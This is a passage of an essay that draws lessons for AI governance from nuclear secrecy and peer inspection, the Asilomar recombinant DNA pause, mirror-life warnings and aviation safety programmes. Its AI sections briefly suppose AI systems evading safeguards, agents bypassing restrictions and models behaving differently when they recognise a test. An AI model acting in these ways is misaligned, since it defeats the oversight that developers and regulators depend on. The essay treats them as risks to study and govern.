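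- Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb and expected a long monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that Soviet industry was too backward to copy it soon.
- Stalin was fully committed to his own bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.
- The two governments trusted each other less and less as they quarrelled over Europe and Iran.

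In their view, better policymaking would probably not have been enough, so the failure does not prove that an earlier start would have worked. But some of these obstacles grew with time. In 1944 the United States and the Soviet Union were allies, and Stalin had not yet seen what the bomb could do. Ord points out that Bohr's plan would have risked little, since Soviet spies were already sending the secrets home.

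Oppenheimer's group wrote its plan in about two months, so writing was clearly not the slow part. But the plan relied on the agency being able to "denature" nuclear fuel so that it would work in power plants but not in bombs, which is impossible. More research on safeguards during the war might have revealed this mistake before a diplomatic proposal depended on it.

In September 1944, two senior American science advisers warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union took almost five, testing its first bomb in August 1949. The combined number of American and Soviet warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

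### Three Mile Island and inspection by competitors' engineers

Cooperation on power plant safety came even later. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Operators in Ohio had made a similar mistake with a stuck valve 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed on an effective warning.

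American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, though the law did not require them to. An older edition of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says they committed to it because they recognized that what one company did affected all of them. A second serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant.

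The companies' finances were linked too. Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975 so that the operators of all large reactors must contribute if an accident causes more damage than a plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a commentator highly critical of the official regulator, argues that Three Mile Island made the companies realise they were insuring one another. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but he says it is nearly impossible for a plant to get insurance without it.

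Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, interviewed an executive of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) about how it works. INPO has about 300 staff and borrows another 60 people from the industry. Its teams review plants and monitor their performance continuously. When they find a large enough gap, they document it and its causes, then work with the plant to correct it. INPO also sends other plants reports on accidents and near misses, with recommendations. The chief executives of the electricity companies sit on its board, so the companies it inspects also control it, but the government regulator works alongside it with separate legal powers.

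Nuclear plants became more reliable. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reports industry figures showing that unplanned automatic shutdowns had fallen by almost 90 per cent since 1980. In 1995 the median plant could produce 82.6 per cent of its maximum output, then a record. According to Gallier's interview, INPO set out in 2020 to halve, within ten years, the number of events that could lead to serious accidents, and the industry has beaten the target every year so far.

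It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Nearly all American plants joined at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the government tightened its own rules after the accident. An industry report, NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), credits the companies' safety culture and a strong independent regulator as well as INPO. The figures also come from the industry. They are good evidence that commercial operators can inspect one another for decades while safety improves, but weak evidence that peer inspection would be enough without a regulator.

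### How far the comparison with AI extends

The calculations about the atmosphere worked because physicists had a theory that applied to conditions nobody had produced. They could list the ways hot air gains and loses energy, then compare them. AI researchers have no similar theory to predict what a more capable model will do. The Chicago precautions are a better guide, since the physicists combined several backups and increased the reaction in small steps. AI developers can do the same, although an AI system, unlike a reactor, might try to evade its safeguards. For this reason, Zaidi and Dafoe expect accidents to be harder to prevent with AI.

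The government monopoly on nuclear technology also mattered, because in the 1940s a few states paid for all the work and could stop it. Private companies now lead AI development and sell its results around the world, so proposals for international control of AI have to bind companies as well as governments. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful.

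A monopoly did not guarantee a long lead, either. Ord cites the Soviet spies to argue against building powerful AI first and leaving safety work until just before it becomes dangerous. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he expects a developer's main ideas to reach its rivals within two months to two years, which leaves almost no time for last-minute safety work. His argument needs some adjustment, because the Soviets built their bomb four years after the Americans did. They had the design but lacked uranium and factories, whereas a thief who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

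Those factories made nuclear weapons unusually easy to control. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the type that a uranium bomb needs, and separating it took about 60 per cent of the wartime project's budget. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for AI, since training a leading model requires large numbers of them. But even uranium did not stay scarce. The United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, yet the Soviet Union obtained enough uranium from other sources.

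INPO's example is the easiest to copy but perhaps the least likely to arise on its own. Most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could share solutions without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, and customers might leave a company that has an accident for one of its competitors. The nuclear industry now has the same problem because new reactor developers want to protect their designs. INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so that these developers will talk to it.

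Governments could give AI companies a similar reason to cooperate by making them share the cost of one another's accidents, or insurers could refuse to cover developers that do not accept inspection. Shared liability alone may not be enough, since American reactor operators had been liable for one another's accidents for more than three years before Three Mile Island and founded INPO only after it. A government that wants such inspections before the first serious AI accident would probably have to require them.

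## Biology: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Szilard could not persuade enough physicists in 1939 to withhold their results. In 1974, a group of biologists persuaded their colleagues to postpone experiments because they feared that new methods of joining DNA could create dangerous microbes. In 2024, another group gave a warning much further in advance, about an organism that nobody is likely to be able to build for at least a decade.

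### The halt of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the basic experiment. Researchers take a small loop of DNA out of a bacterium, cut it open with an enzyme and join it to a piece of DNA from another species. They put the enlarged loop back into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. Bacteria altered this way can make foreign proteins such as human insulin.

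The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would reproduce in *E. coli*. When she described the work on a summer course, her instructor was alarmed and telephoned Berg. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the part of the plan that involved *E. coli*. The danger was close, since Mertz had already isolated a DNA loop to carry the viral gene and shown that she could get the loop back into the bacterium, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

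Other laboratories soon found easier methods. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that let scientists splice DNA from different sources, and somebody exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead the work.

Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in July 1974. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines,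 and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the halt. The halt was easier to accept than Szilard's plan because the request came from leaders of the field, including Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had the most to lose by stopping. It also covered only some experiments, and scientists knew they would meet within months to reconsider it.

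### Matching precautions to guesses

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They had to decide whether to end the halt and, if so, how to work safely when hardly anyone had data on the hazards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels and a class of experiments that nobody should do yet:

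| Estimated risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that probably do not make an organism more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, inward airflow, bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
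| High | Work that could create a severe hazard to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | Using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or genes for toxins | No experiments until containment improves |

Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". The panel on animal viruses shows how much they depended on judgement. Most of its members at first thought existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses would be enough, but one, Andrew Lewis, wanted researchers to wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later, the whole panel endorsed both kinds of protection for putting viral DNA into bacteria.

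The main new idea from the conference was to use weakened organisms. Laboratories already had cabinets and filters to contain microbes, but people using them make mistakes. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, encouraged the participants to design bacteria and viruses that would die if they escaped. One group drafted a design for a safer virus overnight. According to the summary statement, such organisms could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but researchers should test them rigorously before relying on them.

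On the last morning, the organisers presented a statement they had written overnight. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter. The new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules.

NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months later. They kept four levels of physical containment, now called P1 to P4, and added three levels of biological containment. The lowest of these used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. For the higher levels, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and send NIH data on how well it survived. The guidelines assigned a physical and a biological level to many kinds of experiment.

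### Testing the fears

The Asilomar statement listed open questions, including how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab and whether foreign DNA helps them do so. It gave this research high priority, but noted that the molecular biologists who made recombinant DNA did not usually do such studies and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, those specialists agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Two British bacteriologists had presented some of the evidence earlier, at the Asilomar conference, where they said K-12 was unlikely to pass its DNA loops to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such arguments.

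The best-known direct test used polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in rodents. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. If the viral DNA escaped the bacteria and caused an infection, the mice would produce antibodies that a blood test could detect. Plans to run the experiment at Fort Detrick in Maryland led to a lawsuit, *Mack v. Califano* (1978), but the experiment went ahead.

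To interpret the results, the team also needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was without bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough to infect them. Mice that ate microgram quantities, roughly a thousand times as much or more, did not become infected.

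None of the mice that swallowed the bacteria became infected either. When injected, some preparations containing two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end did infect mice, though much less readily than the virus itself. NIH found the results reassuring because laboratory workers were most likely to take in the bacteria by swallowing them. Some critics cited the infections in injected mice as evidence that recombinant DNA could carry a tumour virus into an animal by a new route.

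Others objected to the design. Grist relays the historian Susan Wright's criticism, which draws on the transcript of a planning meeting. One participant said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but was politically the wrong direction. Another called the discussion "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The objection has some merit, because a test with one virus in weakened bacteria cannot show that every combination is safe. But the choice of polyoma did not make the test easy to pass, because the virus infects mice at tiny doses and a leak that mattered would probably have shown up.

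### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH published a major revision of its guidelines on 22 December 1978, before the polyoma results appeared in print. It lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. At first, therefore, the Falmouth consensus did more than the experiment to change the rules. NIH did not publish a formal plan for assessing the risks until 1979, four years after Asilomar had called for such research.

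The revision also added a procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH would publish the proposal for comment before its committee voted in public. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months, mostly to lower containment levels and exempt more experiments. By 1983 researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

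NIH took eighteen months, including two rounds of public comment, to act on the Falmouth consensus. It could have acted sooner if the 1976 guidelines had included this procedure. Rules based on guesses need a way to be tightened or loosened as quickly as the evidence changes.

### Verdicts on Asilomar

People often cite Asilomar as an example of scientists who saw a danger early and prevented it. Katja Grace, who wrote the study of Szilard's secrecy campaign, also investigated whether this basic story was true, and MIRI published her interviews with Berg and his co-organiser David Baltimore. The scientists did stop before anyone was hurt. But several groups were already planning the experiments when the letter appeared, so the scientists acted with months of warning rather than decades.

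Its defenders can point out that in a pause of seven months, the scientists agreed on common rules, came up with a new kind of safeguard and allowed most of the research to resume. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* summarises a reassessment by Eva Amsen, who found that the conference has a largely positive legacy and that observers still treat it as a model for debating risk.

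The most common criticism is that the precautions were excessive because the danger proved small. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it wrote the guidelines, argues that this is unfair because nobody could have known in 1975 that the danger was small. He also thinks the technique's later benefits shouldn't be used to defend the precautions. Judging people by what they knew at the time is the right standard for the decision to pause. It is less of an excuse for the slow research afterwards, since the organisers knew in 1975 which questions they needed to answer.

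A second criticism concerns who took part. Berg drew up the final list of participants, mostly molecular biologists whose own work was at stake. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg later observed that the scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not their own. Few had much experience with dangerous microbes. When a bacteriologist asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, thought the conference lacked ecologists with a global point of view.

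The campaign group Science for the People argued in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate their field wisely by themselves, and wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. The question of public involvement soon came up again in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council stopped the higher-containment experiments at Harvard and MIT for six months in 1976. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

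The board's decision supports both sides. The experts had written rules that informed outsiders could accept, and the outsiders were able to judge them. A wider meeting in 1975 might have produced similar rules and provoked less public anger.

Scientists returned to these questions at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of its discussions, argues that much of the thinking that came out of Asilomar equated physical containment with safety. That thinking is little help with engineered crops or microbes intended for release. Berg and colleagues had warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might later raise serious problems, but the conference concentrated on laboratories.

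### Mirror life: a warning a decade ahead

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each main type of molecule. Its DNA is right-handed, and its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks. Mirror life would be made entirely of the opposite forms. It cannot evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day build it.

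Other organisms recognise and attack bacteria largely through molecules whose shapes fit together, and a mirror bacterium's molecules might not fit. The immune systems of people, animals and plants could then fail to respond to it properly, and the viruses and predators that normally limit bacterial populations might not infect or eat it. In the worst case, it could spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species.

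In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published this argument in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of the 38 later estimated in an article for Think Global Health that it was 10 to 30 years away.

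They mainly recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse such projects and proposed controls on the most advanced components. They did not want new limits on research into mirror molecules in general. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they may make longer-lasting drugs.

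Adamala and colleagues rejected the solution that had reopened research at Asilomar. Scientists could try to make a mirror bacterium that depended on a laboratory nutrient, but it might evolve a way around this, and somebody else could deliberately remove the safeguard. They also thought that treatments would protect only a fraction of the people and species at risk, because nobody could deliver them to whole ecosystems. If both arguments are right, it would be too late to start studying the organism once it exists. They wanted to choose a stopping point well before then.

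Scientists appear to lose little by permanently halting work on mirror bacteria. The main proposed use for the bacteria is to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. Scientists would therefore give up much less than they did after the 1974 letter, when they paused some of the most promising experiments in biology.

### From a warning to rules

An early warning does not guarantee that safety research will start early. Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (July 2026), yet the European Union, the United States and China all funded projects on it, some as recently as 2019. Nobody assessed the risks thoroughly until the technology began to look feasible.

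The 2024 article drew a faster response, mostly discussion. The American Association of Immunologists publicised its members' part in the call to stop (AAI, 2025). The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes an October 2025 workshop in Washington that considered lessons from earlier scientific controversies and how to involve the public. The US National Academies held another workshop and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

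The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) repeated the estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away and described this time as a window in which to prevent the risks. In March 2026, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that more people might try.

There has been some research too. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants to scientists who study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (November 2026) reported on a possible method of detecting mirror life. Adamala and colleagues had suggested both kinds of work in case prevention fails, and neither requires anyone to build a mirror organism.

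Binding rules have come more slowly. In June 2026, some of the scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). The following month, BBC Science Focus described several ideas under consideration, including a global moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of long pieces of mirror DNA. It also reported that no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism.

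Scientists find it hardest to agree on where to stop. Some would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. Others say it would be useful for manufacturing drugs and is still far from a living organism. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, wants a wide safety margin, because if the line is just before the final step, crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. He also worries that scientists are already eroding some of the possible lines during the discussion. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes* explains that much of the technology needed for mirror life is being developed for other reasons. The decade of warning may therefore shrink even if nobody works towards mirror bacteria.

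David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that the danger is so great. He points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror building blocks provoked strong immune responses. He adds that some common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Researchers can test these claims with molecules alone, and they have time to do so. But even if better drugs could protect people, they would not address the concern about wild plants and animals.

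### Where the comparison with AI holds

A small field makes it easier to organise a halt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that resembled AI development, including Szilard's campaign and Asilomar. Self-governance efforts seemed more likely when the field was small, the risk was salient and the government looked ready to step in. Credentialed scientists and gatekeepers such as journals also helped. Frontier AI development meets several of these conditions. It involves fewer organisations than the 1975 Asilomar conference did, and many of their employees have called for ways to slow down.

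The greatest difference between recombinant DNA research and AI research is funding. NIH could make its guidelines mandatory for the institutions it funded, and other federal agencies adopted them, but NIH could not impose them on private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. By 1983, 51 companies had voluntarily registered their safety committees with NIH, which promised to protect their trade secrets.

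Like those companies, nearly all leading AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government cannot stop a dangerous project by withholding a grant. It would have to use the law, its purchasing or control over advanced chips. Confidential review of the kind NIH offered might attract some developers. But a company that expects to earn billions from a model has much more reason to refuse review than a biologist has to build a mirror bacterium.

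Mirror life is also easier to separate from useful related research. Chemists can make mirror drugs without making a mirror organism, whereas AI developers often cannot remove a dangerous ability without losing a useful one, and rely on classifiers and vetting instead.

In both fields, research can create the hazard it is meant to examine. Fredrickson notes that the biologists had put off the experiments that could have shown whether the fears were justified. The polyoma team got around this by using a virus that infects mice as a stand-in, and a blood test could establish whether an infection had occurred. AI researchers use models with deliberately planted faults as stand-ins, but these are harder to interpret because real faults may look different.

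## Aviation: coordinated research against a forecast rise in accidents

Airline safety engineers in the early 1990s had three decades of accident records and could calculate how many crashes to expect if safety didn't improve, whereas biologists at Asilomar had to guess how dangerous their experiments were. If air traffic doubles and the crash rate per flight stays the same, the number of crashes each year also doubles.

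### A crash every week

In *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (1992), the Boeing engineer Earl Weener reported that the accident rate had barely changed in 15 years. Airlines worldwide were losing about 1.5 large jets per million flights. At that rate, they would lose about 22 jets a year with 15 million annual flights, and about 52, or one a week, with 35 million.

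Similar forecasts had circulated for years before the US government acted. In March 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* warned of a major accident worldwide every two or three weeks soon after 2000. Weener projected only five more accidents a year by 2005, because he expected newer aircraft to keep lowering the accident rate a little. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) cites a Boeing forecast that an airliner would crash almost weekly by 2015 unless the rate fell.

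The commission did not print Boeing's calculation, but Weener's rate gives about the same answer when applied to actual later traffic. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 33.1 million departures in 2025. At Weener's rate, airlines would have lost about 50 aircraft that year, but they lost six. That count excludes the Air India crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet classified it.

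The forecast alone did not produce a coordinated response. FlightGlobal notes that airlines had heard before the 1990s that more crashes would drive passengers away, yet that decade had more fatal accidents than the one before. Thirteen major accidents killed 841 people on US airlines between July 1994 and January 1997. President Clinton set up the commission in the summer of 1996, after a TWA airliner exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board.

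In February 1997 the commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, projected that at an unchanged rate, fatal airline accidents in the United States would rise from six a year to nine by 2007. Meeting the target would reduce the number to fewer than two.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

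Earlier efforts had produced more than a thousand recommendations, but the groups that made them often did not work together. In January 1997 the airlines' association, Boeing and the main pilots' union formed a joint team, as Bozin describes. The team soon combined with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the space agency NASA. With other manufacturers and unions, they became the Commercial Aviation Safety Team.

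Membership was voluntary, but each organisation sent senior officials who could commit it to act. According to AeroSafety World (2007), members expected everyone to support a decision once they had reached it. They also agreed not to pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission.

The team began with crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground or water. Its analysts wrote out the sequence of events in ten well-documented accidents and identified everything that had gone wrong. They then proposed 106 interventions and scored each for how well it would have prevented the accidents. Another group checked whether the highest-scoring ones were technically possible, affordable and quick enough to introduce. This left eight projects, with plans that specified who would do what, by when and at what cost.

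As the team studied other kinds of accident, projects began to compete for money. A permanent group of analysts ranked them by scoring each past accident for severity and estimating how much each project would have reduced its risk. Suppose the scores add up to 10, and a new warning device would have had an 80 per cent chance of preventing each of three crashes that score 1, and a 20 per cent chance of preventing one that scores 0.5. The device would have removed 2.5 points, or a quarter of the risk. The team could compare that reduction with the device's price and with the reductions other projects offered.

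According to slides by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, its specialists proposed more than 900 interventions, which the team reduced to a plan of 70 projects. AeroSafety World put the cost at $540 million over 13 years, and the expected savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year.

GAO reviewed the wider FAA programme in 2000 and found the method reasonable, but the teams had made most progress on problems that others had already studied. Work on loss of control, the largest cause of fatal airline accidents in the United States, had just begun. Five teams had started to introduce their measures, but only one had a way to tell whether its measures worked. Fatal accidents were too rare to show the effect of a single change, so GAO wanted the teams to count the less serious events that usually precede such accidents.

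### How much the programme achieved

By the government's own measure, the industry missed the target. The US Department of Transportation's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* gives a fall of 63 per cent by 2007. Other measures gave larger figures:

| Measure for US airlines | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents, official result | 1994–96 to 2007 | 63% |
| Deaths per year, from 266 to 28 | 1994–96 to 2005–07 | 89% |
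| Fatal accident rate, as the team calculated it | 1996 to 2007 | 82% |
| Estimated risk removed by the team's projects | By September 2007 | 73% |
| Risk of death, according to the FAA | 1998 to 2008 | 83% |

The fall in deaths is partly due to the choice of starting point. The years 1994 to 1996 were unusually deadly, averaging 266 deaths a year, compared with about 176 over the decade from 1988 to 1997. Luck may also have contributed, since the official result reflects a drop from only about six fatal accidents a year to two. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team.

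MIT News reports that the risk to airline passengers has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. If American airlines would have followed that trend without the programme, it reduced the remaining risk by about a quarter using the official figure, or by two-thirds using the FAA's. These estimates may understate the programme's effect, because the US accident rate had been flat for about two decades before it began.

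Worldwide figures don't show whether the team's measures caused the fall either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported a calculation by William Voss, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, that at the 1996 rate there would have been 30 major accidents worldwide in 2006. There were 11, also a fall of 63 per cent. Better aircraft, sold everywhere, could explain why the two figures match, but so could the team's measures, which other countries had also adopted, including China, which committed to 27 of them.

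The evidence is clearer for some individual safeguards. American airlines had several collisions with terrain each year until 1975, when the FAA required a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In Weener's figures, such accidents then fell to zero and stayed there for years. The team later promoted a version that gives an earlier warning by comparing the aircraft's position with a map. Airlines began installing it before the FAA required them to. The programme probably got known remedies into use sooner, though nobody can say exactly how many crashes it prevented.

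### Reporting mistakes without punishment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Under its Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe what went wrong, and analysts remove identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally does not fine or suspend people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days, unless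 a crime or an accident was involved.

The White House commission concluded that people would withhold safety information if sharing it could reveal trade secrets, lead to their dismissal or expose them to legal action. In the late 1990s the FAA extended protected reporting to programmes at individual airlines. In 2017 a crew that had mistakenly landed on a taxiway explained that they had seen only the taxiway's lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and staff could fix the hazard before it confused anyone else.

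Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. Airlines therefore also analyse flight recordings. US Airways found from its recordings that many of its aircraft were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply, although none had crashed. The FAA changed the approach procedure. Airlines also pooled their recordings and found that the terrain warning often sounded at Reno, Nevada, when there was no danger, so pilots could learn to ignore it.

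Rival airlines share this information because they use the same airports and many of the same aircraft, so a hazard that causes a near miss at one airline may cause a crash at another. Like the nuclear operators who inspect one another, they also depend on shared public confidence. By 2018 the FAA's pooled database covered 99 per cent of American airline operations. Recordings of safe flights have become more important as crashes have become rarer, because investigators have far fewer accidents to learn from. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) gives one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025.

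### What engineers learned only from crashes

These methods work best on dangers that have already appeared in some form. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them without knowing the cause and resumed flights in March. Another broke up about two weeks later. The two breakups killed 56 people.

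Repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. De Havilland knew about this danger, and had put a section of cabin through the equivalent of some 16,000 flights. But its engineers had first tested the same section's strength at much higher pressure, which unintentionally made the metal more resistant to cracks. After the crashes, government researchers put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The two aircraft that crashed had made about 1,290 and 900 flights.

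Sixty years later, aviation had a powerful regulator and far more data, but Boeing's 737 MAX still had a fatal design fault. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft might stall. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees.

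In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The day before, another crew had regained control of the same plane after the same fault, but they left important details out of their report. In December the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, and American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months.

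GAO warned in 2000 that past accidents might not predict future ones, especially as technology changed. The FAA replied that work on future hazards was already under way, and GAO withdrew its recommendation. The 737 MAX also shows that correctly forecasting more crashes does not protect passengers if the regulator acts too late.

### Applying aviation's methods to AI

AI developers can use the same arithmetic for common, minor failures. If an agent bypasses a restriction once in every million tasks, ten million tasks a day will produce ten incidents a day, and a hundred million will produce a hundred. A developer that expects usage to grow tenfold therefore needs to cut the rate by 90 per cent to keep the number of incidents the same. But nobody has a measured rate for AI-caused catastrophes, so a similar calculation cannot show how soon one will happen.

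Developers also have plenty of minor failures to study, and can record what their agents do much as airlines record flights. These records are harder to interpret than flight data because an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas carrying a recorder doesn't change how an aircraft flies. The Comet is also a warning that engineers can run a long, careful test without noticing how the thing they are testing differs from the real product.

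Aviation's slow pace is a bigger obstacle. The team's first group of analysts took about a year to report, and the group on loss of control took 15 months. That was acceptable because airliners stay in service for decades, and one of the jets lost in 2025 was 46 years old. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an analysis that took a year could describe a model several versions out of date. AI companies could still use the team's way of ranking projects, but they would have to automate much of the analysis and focus on faults that persist from one model to the next.

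Airlines also cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. American AI developers do not need a comparable licence to release a model. A licensing agency could require them to fix a known fault before release, though the 737 MAX shows that the agency would need enough experts of its own to check developers' claims.

AI companies share some of the airlines' interest in public trust, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But while an airline can report a badly lit runway without revealing anything useful to a rival, a useful report about an AI failure may reveal how a company trains its models. A neutral body like NASA could remove the sensitive details before companies share incidents. Hiding the source of a report would be harder than in aviation, however, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI models,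 while dozens of airlines fly similar aircraft.
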